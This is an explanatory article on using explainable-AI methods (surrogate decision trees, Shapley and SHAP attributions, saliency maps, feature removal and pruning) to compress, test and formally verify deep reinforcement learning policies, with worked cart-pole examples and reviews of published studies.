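# Using explainable AI to compress, test and verify deep reinforcement learning policies

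## Policies, explanations and the measures used to compare them

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it learns to favour actions that bring in more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Such networks play video games, control robots and plan maintenance budgets. But an engineer cannot tell from a network's numerical weights why it brakes in one situation and accelerates in another, or where it will go wrong. Explainable reinforcement learning is a set of methods meant to provide this information. Some identify the inputs a choice depends on, some pick out the decisions that matter most, and some convert the network into a short list of rules. An engineer can then delete inputs that the network ignores,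 or check the rules far more thoroughly than the network itself.

### Cart-pole and the basic terms

Cart-pole, a standard practice task, is simple enough to illustrate the definitions. The *Cart Pole* documentation from Gymnasium, a software library of such tasks, describes a pole hinged to a cart that slides along a track. At each step the agent receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then takes one of two actions, pushing the cart left or right, always with the same force. Every step earns a reward of 1. An episode, or one attempt from start to finish, ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

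Researchers model a task like this as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has four main parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Cart-pole is deterministic after the start, so each action in a given state leads to one next state with probability 1. In other tasks, the same state and action can lead to different next states. For example, a bridge left unrepaired this year may or may not get worse.

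A policy, written π, maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. The return is the total reward in one episode, which in cart-pole is the number of steps before the episode ends. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a perfect 500-step episode has a discounted return of about 99.

Two functions describe how good a position is. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if the agent follows π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s, whatever π would have done there, and follows π afterwards:

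$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

If 300 steps of an episode remain and the pole is almost upright, a push either way is easy to correct, so both actions have an undiscounted Q-value of 300. If the pole is instead tipping quickly to the right, pushing right brings the cart back under it and still has a Q-value of 300, while pushing left ends the episode in two steps and has a Q-value of 2.

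The second situation is a critical state, in which a wrong action loses much of the remaining return. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if the Q-value of its best action exceeds the average over all actions by more than a chosen threshold. For the upright pole the difference is 0, and for the tipping pole it is 300 − 151 = 149. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) instead uses the variance of the Q-values across actions, which is also zero when the choice of action makes no difference. Both definitions require a decent estimate of the Q-function and a threshold that someone has to choose.

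### How training produces a network, and what its score leaves out

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) introduces the field through two algorithms that recur throughout the literature. One is the deep Q-network (DQN), which takes the state as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. The policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. Training replays stored steps from past episodes. For each step, the algorithm computes a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, and adjusts the weights slightly to move the estimate closer to the target.

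Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. Its network outputs a probability for each action, and training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the policy's average in that state, and less likely if it turned out worse. PPO also limits how much a single update can change these probabilities, since large changes tend to destabilise training. Both algorithms train the network only to increase return, so neither will correct a network that gets a high return by relying on an irrelevant input.

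Average return is also the usual test of whether training worked, but it is weak evidence of how a policy behaves in rare situations. In cart-pole, for example, every episode starts with all four state variables within 0.05 of zero, and a good policy keeps the pole near upright from there. The policy rarely encounters a pole that is at 10 degrees and falling, so even a perfect score of 500 is little evidence of what it would do in that situation.

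Rare failures also take many episodes to detect. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that a tester needs at least 1/ε episodes to be confident that a policy's failure rate is below ε. One of their examples is a simulated humanoid whose task is to stay on its feet. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in every 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a test of 1,000 episodes has less than a 1% chance of including a fall. For a 95% chance, the tester would need around 330,000 episodes, more than were used to train the agent. The falls also barely affect the average return. Even if each one forfeits the whole episode's reward, they lower the mean by only about a thousandth of a percent.

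A further difficulty is that more episodes alone do not show which situations a policy cannot handle. Huang and colleagues imagine a passenger who hears that a self-driving car has covered a million miles without causing an accident. The passenger still does not know when to take the wheel.

### What an explanation can cover

Some explanations concern a single decision. For example, an explanation might say that a cart-pole policy pushed right at step 212 mainly because of the pole's angular velocity. Others concern a set of states, such as the twenty moments in an episode when the choice of push mattered most, or a region of states that the policy treats alike. The broadest describe the whole policy. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a cart-pole policy in the form of a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions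 about the inputs that ends in an action. When the cart is far to the left, the tree pushes it right, unless the cart is moving left and the pole is leaning far to the left and still falling that way. In that case, it pushes left to keep the pole from falling. The rule for the right side is the mirror image. In the middle of the track, the choice depends on the pole's angle, its angular velocity and the cart's velocity.

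*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) uses the common terms "local" for explanations of one decision and "global" for explanations of the whole model. Local explanations are easily mistaken for global ones. If angular velocity drove one push, it may not drive most of them, and checking this requires collecting local explanations over many states and looking for a pattern.

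Explanation methods also differ in what they do to the network. Some leave it unchanged, for instance by measuring how strongly each input affects the output. Others alter it, say by cutting off an input, to see whether the behaviour changes. The altered network is a new policy and needs its own evaluation. A third group replaces the network with a surrogate policy, a simpler policy that imitates it. The resulting tree or formula can be inspected, but Milani and colleagues point out that the reader then understands the approximation, not the original. This hardly matters if the engineer deploys the surrogate, but if the network stays in use, any conclusion drawn from the surrogate is only as reliable as the match between the two.

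Researchers have not settled on one way to classify work on explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them first by what they explain (a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action) and then by how they explain it. Cheng and colleagues use four levels: the features of an observation, the critical steps of an episode, the training data that shaped the policy, and the policy model itself. The two schemes overlap a good deal, but only the second has a separate level for training data. Saulières counts 88 works that produce a readable policy, of which 54 learn one from the start and 34 build a surrogate for an existing policy. Of the 34 surrogates, 17 are decision trees.

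### Fidelity, return and size

Three measures come up whenever somebody proposes a surrogate. Fidelity is the share of states in which the surrogate chooses the same action as the original. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, write it as

$$F(\hat\pi, \pi) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\}$$

where π̂ is the surrogate, S is the set of states in the comparison, and the bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Return is what the surrogate earns when it runs the task on its own, often as a percentage of the original's return. Size is a count of parts, for a tree usually its nodes.

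A fidelity score depends on which states are in S. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) computes fidelity on 20,000 state-action pairs held back from training, which guards against a tree that has only memorised its examples. But test states taken from the original policy's own episodes leave out states that only the surrogate's mistakes would lead to. Exact matching also makes little sense when actions are continuous, like a steering angle, so *ORCAID* (2026), a method for such tasks, measures the mean squared difference between the two policies' actions. Cheng and colleagues instead use "fidelity" to mean how much an agent's performance drops after a researcher disturbs the inputs or steps that an explanation marks as important. This tests the explanation, so the scores are not comparable with rates of agreement.

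A copy of a policy can have high fidelity and still earn a low return. Suppose the original policy keeps the pole up for all 500 steps of a cart-pole episode, and a copy picks the same action in 495 of those 500 states, giving it a fidelity of 99%. If the five mismatches fall around step 60, when the pole is tipping, the copy drops the pole and finishes with a return of perhaps 65, a loss of 87%. A different copy could disagree in 100 states where the pole is upright and any push is easy to correct. It would have a fidelity of 80% and could still score 500.

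*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes a task in which a copy of a policy can have near-perfect fidelity, meaning it almost always chooses the same action as the original, and still earn nothing. The agent starts in the middle of a corridor with 99 cells on each side. Stepping down from the second-to-last cell on the left earns 300, reaching the last cell on the right earns between 299 and 300, and everywhere else earns nothing. The best policy walks left and steps down at the second-to-last cell. A copy that always walks left agrees with it in 99 of the 100 states the copy passes through, but misses the step down and earns 0. A copy that always walks right agrees in only one of its 100 states, the last, where only one move is possible, but earns over 299. Lengthening the corridor brings the first copy's fidelity arbitrarily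 close to 100%, while its return stays at zero.

The same gap between fidelity and return appears in practice. Qian and colleagues trained a DQN on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and fitted three surrogates to it. Linear regression failed badly at the task. The decision tree matched the network in 78.0% of states but kept only 45.6% of its return. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action and takes the highest, matched the network in 73.0% of states and reached 198.4% of its return. That gain is less impressive because this DQN was one of the weaker agents in the study and had plenty of room for improvement. An earlier paper, Qian and Zhao's *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), reported a surrogate for a Ms. Pac-Man policy that performed poorly despite 82.9% fidelity, and a tree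 for the game RoadRunner that outperformed its original with a fidelity of only 54.7%.

Fidelity can also be high because a policy is trivial to copy. Some policies in the 2026 study took the same action throughout their episodes, so every surrogate matched them. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary diagnostic. That makes sense for a surrogate meant to replace the network, but it is harder to defend for one meant to explain it, because a tree that gets a higher return than the network by acting differently is a poor guide to what the network does.

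Tree size is a separate measure, and it affects how much of a policy a person can understand by reading it. Bastani and colleagues extracted a cart-pole tree that earned the maximum return of 200 in their version of the task and is easy to read, with only three nodes (one question and two answers). The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* have about 1,800 internal nodes at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. A person can trace a single decision through at most 20 questions, but can't realistically understand the whole policy by reading the tree. Node counts also make some kinds of tree look simpler than they are, because a node that tests a weighted sum of several inputs can express a more complex rule than a node that tests one input, and is harder to read.

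### Testing and verification

Testing means running a policy and looking for failures. *DreamTest* (2026) describes the targets as the configurations (set-ups of the task) on which the trained agent still fails. Testing can show that a policy has failures but cannot rule them out. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) ran up to 100,000 test cases on each agent and found that some failures cluster in blocks while others are scattered points. A search that concentrates on suspicious regions finds the blocks efficiently but can easily miss the scattered points.

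Verification aims to rule out failures, which requires a model of the task. An MDP leaves the choice of action open, but a policy fixes the action in every state. Together they give the induced Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability for each step from one to the next. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) includes a model small enough to work through by hand. From the start, action A leads to the goal with probability 0.3 and to a middle state with probability 0.7. Action B leads to failure with probability 0.6 and to the middle state with probability 0.4. From the middle state, the only action leads to the goal with probability 0.8 and to failure with probability 0.2. A policy that picks A therefore fails with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and one that picks B fails with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68.

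Model checking is this kind of calculation done by software on much larger models. The user supplies the model and a precise property, such as "the agent never reaches a failure state", and the program computes whether the property holds, or with what probability. It accounts for rare paths as well as common ones, whereas sampling handles rare paths poorly. But the result applies only to the model. Gross calculated that a policy for maintaining three bridges had a 3.5% probability of violating its safety requirement over 20 years, but cautions that the deterioration rates used are artificial. The probability for real bridges could be quite different.

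Bastani and colleagues used verification to find a flaw that testing had missed. They extracted a 31-node decision tree from a neural network that played a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The tree played perfectly in tests. They then wrote the rules of the game and the tree as logical constraints and had a solver search for any starting position from which the tree loses. The solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. After the researchers made the paddle slightly longer, the solver proved that the tree never loses, given frictionless motion, perfect bounces and a minimum ball speed. The neural network did not have this flaw, but the researchers could not tell whether it had others.

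## Measuring which inputs a policy relies on

A cart-pole policy receives four numbers, but it may base nearly all of its choices on two of them. An attribution is a number that measures how much one input contributed to a policy's choice. Engineers use attributions to find inputs they might delete and to check that a policy responds to the right inputs. Common attribution methods can give different results for the same network, largely because they use different definitions of an absent input.

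### Shuffling, nudging and sharing credit

Permutation importance is the simplest method. An engineer measures the policy's error on a batch of states, for instance how often its choice differs from an expert's, then shuffles the values of one input across the batch. In cart-pole, shuffling cart velocity would leave each state with its own position, angle and angular velocity but a cart velocity from another moment. The resulting increase in error is the importance of cart velocity. The method simulates an absent input by replacing its value with a realistic one from a different state.

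Gradient sensitivity measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. For a policy π, a state s and an input j, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, define it as

$$g_j(s) = \left|\frac{\partial \pi(s)}{\partial s_j}\right|$$

and average it over many states. Here no input is ever absent, since the method only nudges each one around its present value. It can therefore miss an input that matters a great deal. Suppose a policy runs an air compressor at full power because the pressure is far too low. A slightly higher pressure reading would leave the compressor at full power, so the gradient is zero, even though low pressure is the whole reason for the decision.

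Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a 100-seat parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties can pass a vote together, but none can alone. If the parties join a coalition one at a time in random order, the second to arrive always supplies the majority, and each party is equally likely to be second. All three therefore have a Shapley value of 1/3.

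For a policy, the players are the inputs and the payout is the output. Let F be the set of all inputs, and let v(C) be the output when only the inputs in a subset C are available. The Shapley value of input i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change in output when input i is added to the inputs in C. The fraction in front is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in C come before i. The Shapley values of all the inputs add up to the difference between the output with every input available and the output with none. An input that never changes v has a Shapley value of zero.

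A network needs a value for every input, so computing v(C) requires a way to fill in the inputs outside C. One option is to set each absent input to a fixed baseline, such as zero. SHAP, a popular software package for computing Shapley values, instead draws replacements from a background set of recorded states. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, samples many subsets of inputs, fills in the missing inputs from the background set, runs the network on each result and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. The coefficients of that model are the SHAP values.

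Sampling is necessary because the number of subsets doubles with every input. Cart-pole's 4 inputs have 16 subsets, but 36 inputs have about 69 billion. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains one network to predict the policy's output from partial inputs and another to predict the Shapley values directly. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 inputs and 53 states, small enough for exact calculation, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Training also converged on a version with 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, after roughly two million updates in total, but that version is too large to compute the exact values needed to check the results.

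### The action, its probability or the return

The formula works for any output v, but the result depends on which v is chosen. For a continuous action such as a motor's torque, v can be the action itself. For discrete actions, v is usually the probability of one action, because actions such as "left" and "right" can't be meaningfully averaged. Other choices for v are the network's estimate of the return and the return the policy actually collects when some inputs are missing.

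*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows that an input can affect the predicted return without affecting the agent's action or actual return. In one small grid, the best move is north from every square. Each move costs 1 and reaching the goal earns 10, so the return is 8 from the two squares in the lower row and 9 from the two in the upper row. With neither coordinate available, the average prediction is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row lowers the prediction to 8, so the row coordinate gets an attribution of −0.5 for the predicted return. But the agent would go north without knowing its row, so the coordinate contributes nothing to the action or the actual return.

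The opposite happens in noughts and crosses. A perfect player facing a perfect opponent always draws, so the predicted return is 0 in every position and all nine squares get an attribution of zero, including the two whose marks force the player to block. Hiding those marks from the policy would make it play worse, and an attribution of the actual return measures this effect.

An input can also affect the action without affecting the return. If a road sign makes a car turn left at a junction where both routes are equally short, the sign affects the turn but not the journey time. Some inputs even reduce the return. In a taxi task, giving the policy the passenger's destination but not the pickup location makes it more likely to drive to the destination with an empty cab.

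Differences of this kind may explain why two methods gave different results in Ebensperger, Razzaghi and colleagues, *Enhancing Runway Configuration Assistant Model*, a study of a tool that recommends which runways an airport should use. SHAP ranked wind as the most important input at Charlotte, Dallas/Fort Worth and Denver. Permutation importance also ranked wind first at Charlotte and Dallas/Fort Worth, but ranked the hour of the day first at Denver. SHAP measured how much each input contributed to the tool's output, while permutation importance measured how much the tool's accuracy depended on each input. That accuracy was only 53% at Denver, against about 80% at the other airports. The researchers also averaged the SHAP values of the hourly inputs in groups of six instead of adding them, which makes the hour look less important than it was. They took agreement between the two methods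 as evidence that the SHAP values were accurate, and by that standard the SHAP values for Denver are in doubt.

### When two inputs always agree

Suppose a car has two speed sensors, x₁ and x₂, which always give the same reading. The policy brakes when a score exceeds 2.5. One network computes the score as 2x₁ + x₂ and another as 3x₁. As long as the sensors agree, both networks produce the same score, take the same actions and earn the same return, so the reward does not determine which one training produces.

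The two networks have different attributions. In the state (1, 1), both scores are 3. With absent inputs set to a baseline of 0, making x₁ available to the first network adds 2 and making x₂ available adds 1, in either order, so the Shapley values are (2, 1). In the second network they are (3, 0). The gradients equal the Shapley values in both networks. The score 103x₁ − 100x₂ also produces identical behaviour, but its attributions are (103, −100).

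The problem comes from evaluating the network at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur during training. Training does not constrain the output there, so the split of credit between the sensors depends partly on chance. The split still reflects how the network responds to those inputs. If the second sensor fails and reads 0 while the first reads 1, the first network's score drops to 2 and the car doesn't brake, whereas the second network's score stays at 3 and the car brakes.

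Filling gaps with values drawn independently of the available inputs is called the off-manifold or marginal approach, because it can create states that lie outside the data. Beechey and colleagues proposed an on-manifold version for reinforcement learning in 2023. It averages the output only over states that the policy visits and that match the available inputs:

$$v(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\, f(s')$$

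Here f is the output to be explained, s_C is the set of available input values, and p^π(s' | s_C) is the probability that the agent is in state s' given those values. In the example, x₁ = 1 implies x₂ = 1, so the score is 3 as soon as either input is available. If the average score over all states is 0, the first input added gets an attribution of 3 and the second gets 0. Averaging over both orders gives attributions of (1.5, 1.5) for all three networks.

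This removes the ambiguity, but it also gives half the credit to x₂ in a network that ignores x₂. Beechey and colleagues accept this, arguing that changes in a policy's output mean little when the policy is run on impossible states, and that neural networks tend to use every input to some degree anyway. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) adds that off-manifold values can hide a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive attribute. However, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that off-manifold values can show which of two correlated inputs a model uses, which helps with debugging, and that they are much easier to estimate. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) offers a compromise that limits the replacements to a region near the data. In a test with an input that the model ignored,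 its results were much less sensitive to correlation than on-manifold values were.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends off-manifold values for explaining a model and on-manifold values for exploring relationships in the data. This rule is sensible for predicting what would happen if a sensor failed, but on-manifold values are usually better for finding out what information a decision rests on. Neither kind of value shows whether a policy could learn to do without an input, since a network retrained without x₁ could use 3x₂ instead.

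### Saliency maps and the stories read from them

When a policy plays a video game from the screen, its inputs are pixels, and researchers usually display the attributions as a heat map over the image, called a saliency map. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) describe four kinds in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. Maps based on gradients appeared in 2016. In 2017, researchers made maps by blurring a small patch of the screen and measuring how the policy's output changed, and in 2018 they made maps by masking whole objects. The maps of 2019 used attention, a part of some networks that weights regions of the image.

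Researchers have used saliency maps to make claims about what an agent had learned. Atrey and colleagues found 46 such claims in 11 papers, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues tested claims of this kind by changing the game itself. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and a popular explanation of how agents play is that they learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. Saliency maps do highlight the tunnel. If the explanation were right, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight faded in one direction and grew stronger in the other, so it seems to have depended on where the tunnel was on the screen.

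In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the displayed score, which suggested that the agent used it to navigate the board. The researchers froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, so the score did affect its play. Yet the highlighting stayed almost the same, and its changes correlated only weakly with the changes in reward, between 0.04 and 0.27. The tests also did not support a third explanation, that the agent watches for nearby enemies. Moving enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on how strongly the maps highlighted them.

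The researchers tested only three hypotheses about two games, which they picked because the patterns were striking or well known. Still, the results support their advice to use saliency maps to form hypotheses and then test these by experiment. Later work with Shapley values has found similar limits. Campana (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Tasks*, found that Shapley explanations of robot policies often need a lot of extra data analysis before anyone can follow the policy's logic. Beechey and Şimşek show a heat map of a Mastermind board in which the most recent guesses get most of the credit and a redundant early guess gets almost none. This fits a logical strategy, but they warn against overinterpreting it. The map shows a single position from the largest version of the game, where they could not check the values.

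### Testing SHAP by hiding inputs

Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024) tested whether the inputs that SHAP ranks highest are the ones a policy needs most, in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*. They used six simulated control tasks, one landing a spacecraft and five making a robot move forward quickly. The policies had 8 to 27 inputs and controlled two to eight motors or engines at once.

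They first checked how many background states KernelSHAP needs, using values computed with 1,000 background states as the reference. The error shrank roughly with the square root of the number of randomly sampled states, and choosing representative states by clustering gave smaller errors for the same number. By their criterion, about five states were enough, which helps because a run on one of the larger robots can take hours. This check covers only the precision of the estimates, not whether readers interpret them correctly.

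The main experiment computed SHAP values for the policy's actions in 1,000 states. An input's importance was its average absolute SHAP value, scaled by how much each action normally varies and averaged over the actions. The experiment then hid one input at a time by fixing it at its average value, and ran the policy for 100 episodes. If SHAP importance predicts how much the policy needs an input, hiding an important input should lead to a low return, so importance and return should have a strong negative correlation.

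| Task | Inputs | Action dimensions | Correlation of importance with return after hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | −0.91 |
| LunarLander (continuous) | 8 | 2 | −0.83 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | −0.69 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | −0.56 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | −0.53 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | −0.04 |

SHAP did well on the two simplest tasks. On Ant and HalfCheetah, SHAP importance accounted for only about 30% of the variation in return, and hiding some low-ranked inputs did more damage than hiding high-ranked ones. In the worst of these cases, the robot fell over or reached a position that ended the episode early. SHAP measured how much an input changed the action, but in a delicate task a small change in the action can topple the robot.

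The ranking was useless on Hopper, a one-legged robot, because hiding any of the policy's 11 inputs caused a drastic drop from its normal score of about 3,660. The researchers then trained new policies from scratch, each with one input missing. For eight of the 11 inputs, the new policy earned around 3,000 or more, so the original network had come to rely on inputs that the task doesn't strictly require. The test may also cause part of the drop, because fixing one input at its average can create a combination of values that never occurred in training, as off-manifold Shapley values also do.

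Hiding several inputs together often ruined a policy that still worked when any one of them was hidden. In Swimmer, when the angle of the front segment was hidden, the robot did very well in some episodes and stopped moving in others, a split that the average return didn't show. The policy still received the segment's angular velocity, but this is zero at both ends of a swing, so it doesn't indicate which end the segment has reached.

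### A compressed-air controller

Bezold and colleagues applied several of these methods to a policy for a tool factory's compressed-air system, which has two variable-speed compressors and one fixed-speed compressor. The policy's inputs are the air pressure, demand forecasts in five-second steps, and each compressor's current load, and its outputs are target settings for the compressors. The researchers trained the policy in a simulation based on about two weeks of factory data. On a representative day from those data, the system used about 4% less energy with the policy than with the installed controller, mainly because the policy avoided unnecessarily high pressure.

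They computed SHAP values for 120 random states against a background of 1,024. In one case, with pressure at its minimum and no demand forecast, low pressure raised the output by 5.55 units and the forecast lowered it by 5.24, so the two nearly cancelled out. On average across all the states, pressure was the most important input in all four versions of the system they tried.

The researchers checked these attributions in several ways, including by computing gradients at 800 random states. The gradients also ranked pressure first every time, but they differed from SHAP on the other inputs. With three compressors and one forecast, the forecast scored 99% as high as pressure by SHAP and 54% as high by gradient. With three forecasts, the load of one compressor scored 28% as high as pressure by SHAP and only 8% by gradient. This is probably because compressors switch on in steps, and a gradient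 does not capture a step unless the state is right at its edge.

A more direct check was to hold the pressure fixed at values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar, raise the forecast demand from zero to far beyond capacity, and record what the policy did. At lower pressures, output rose with demand, as an engineer would expect. With several compressors, output rose in jumps as extra machines came on. This test gives stronger evidence than a plausible ranking of inputs, because a policy that reacted to pressure in the wrong direction could have the same ranking.

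The researchers also computed SHAP values for a policy after only five rounds of training. A compressor's load ranked first, ahead of pressure and the forecasts. The expected ranking therefore doesn't appear automatically, but having it doesn't prove that a policy is good. In Campana's robot experiments, the important inputs already had high rankings well before training found the best policy.

The low scores for compressor load may understate how much the policy relies on it. The researchers explained the sum of all the compressor settings, so an input that shifts work from one compressor to another can strongly affect each setting but barely change the total. A policy might use compressor load in this way.

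The forecasts have the same problem as the two speed sensors. In the version with five forecasts, the third forecast's score was 49% of pressure's and the second's was only 14%, although the two are for moments five seconds apart. Factory demand probably changes little in that time, so the gap may be an accident of training. An engineer could avoid this by treating all the forecasts as one input, as Beechey and colleagues suggest for policies with very many inputs.

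## Removing inputs and connections from the network

Attributions help an engineer identify inputs that a policy might not need. In feature elimination, the engineer removes one of these inputs and measures the effect. The engineer can either cut the input out of the existing network or train a new network without it, and the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same input. Engineers also remove connections deeper in the network, mainly to make a policy small and fast enough for cheap hardware.

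### Cutting an input or retraining without it

Each unit in a network's first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function σ. For unit j,

$$h_j = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_i W_{ji}\,x_i + b_j\Bigr)$$

An engineer can remove input i by setting W_ji to zero for every j, which zeroes column i of the weight matrix. This takes no training, and afterwards the input cannot affect any action.

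The drawback is that the cut network behaves exactly as the original would if input i always read 0. In cart-pole, 0 is an ordinary reading for all four inputs. The compressed-air system, however, runs at around 8 bar. Unless the software rescales its readings, cutting the pressure input is equivalent to a reading of 0 bar, which never occurred in training. A bad result may then show only that the policy handles an impossible reading badly. Adding W_ji times the input's average to each b_j fixes the input at its average instead of 0, but this can still create unfamiliar combinations of readings, as in the tests of SHAP.

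Retraining avoids this problem because the new policy never receives artificial values and its weights can adapt to the remaining inputs. But it requires a full training run for every set of inputs. It also tests whether the task requires an input, whereas cutting tests whether the existing policy relies on it. The Hopper policy, for example, relied on every input, but the task did not require most of them.

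If a policy still does its job without one of its inputs, the task doesn't require that input, but a failure doesn't prove that the input is necessary. If a policy retrained without the input does well, that provides no evidence about whether the original policy used it. If the retrained policy does badly, the cause may just be an unlucky training run.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) examines a policy that chooses doses of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs from 47 measurements of a patient. The policy achieves a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible in the model. Gross cut each input in turn and recomputed this probability. Cutting the input for the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours had by far the largest effect. Permutation importance also ranked this input first, in 93.4% of states. Gross suspects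 that the policy learned to adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition.

The task itself almost certainly doesn't require the previous dose as an input. The model has only 716 patient states, each with its own set of 47 values, and the other 46 values should be enough to tell the states apart. A policy without this input could therefore reach the same survival probability.

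In *Explainable AI-aided Feature Selection and Model Reduction for DRL-based V2X Resource Allocation*, Khan, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) simplified policies that choose radio channels and transmission power for vehicles by removing inputs and retraining. They ranked the inputs by SHAP value and masked them one after another, starting with the least important, until the average reward on stored data changed by more than a set threshold. They then retrained the policies without the inputs masked before that point. For eight pairs of vehicles, the new policies kept about 97% of the original data rate with 28% fewer inputs, 46% fewer weights and 11% less training time.

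The masking step is at best a rough guide to which inputs the task requires. It replaced each value with the input's variance, which may be no more realistic than zero, and it relied on stored data, so it could not measure how a changed action affects later states. The performance of the retrained policies is much better evidence that the removed inputs are unnecessary.

### Recomputing safety after each cut

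Pruning a policy can make accidents more likely without much effect on the average return. Gross and Spieker (2024) therefore measured safety directly in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, using a method called VERINTER. VERINTER takes a trained policy, an MDP of the task and a property such as "the taxi completes two jobs". It builds the induced Markov chain by following the policy's actions from the starting state, and a model checker computes the probability that the property holds. VERINTER then removes some connections, rebuilds the chain because changed actions can lead to states that the original policy never reached, and computes the probability again. The difference between the two probabilities is the exact effect of the pruning within the model, with no sampling error.

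The researchers trained DQN policies on five small tasks and removed one input from each:

| Task | Property | Input removed | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | No collision | x | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Freeway | Crosses the road | px₀ | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Taxi | Completes two jobs | Passenger's x-location | 1 | 1 |
| Stock Market | Avoids bankruptcy | Selling price | 1 | 1 |
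| Crazy Climber | No fall | px₁ | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for Crazy Climber are probably the probability of a fall, since Gross and Spieker describe that policy as one that avoids falls.

In Avoidance, the policy clearly relied on x. But the cut policy acts as though x were always 0, so the drop from 0.68 to 0.25 reflects both the lost information and the effect of a wrong reading. In Taxi, the policy is still certain to complete both jobs without the passenger's x-location as input. This result covers only that property, and the same cut could still change others, such as the chance of running out of fuel.

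Five removals are too few to show how often a policy can work without one of its inputs. Gross and Spieker removed inputs only one at a time, so their results don't show whether inputs that are harmless to remove individually can safely be removed together. VERINTER also needs a policy without memory and a model of the task small enough to check.

VERINTER works with any rule for choosing which connections to remove. On Taxi, the researchers compared magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero, with random pruning, which they repeated ten times. They applied both to the first layer and tracked the probabilities of three safety-related events. Magnitude pruning removed more connections before these probabilities changed, as expected, since a weight near zero usually contributes little to a unit's total.

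Pruning other layers showed no consistent pattern, so early layers were not always more important than late ones. The probability of completing two jobs rose slightly when about 42% of the first layer was pruned. The unpruned policy already had a probability of 1, so this was presumably a recovery from a dip at lighter pruning. A search that stops at the first drop in safety could therefore miss a smaller network that is just as safe.

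### Pruning for size and speed

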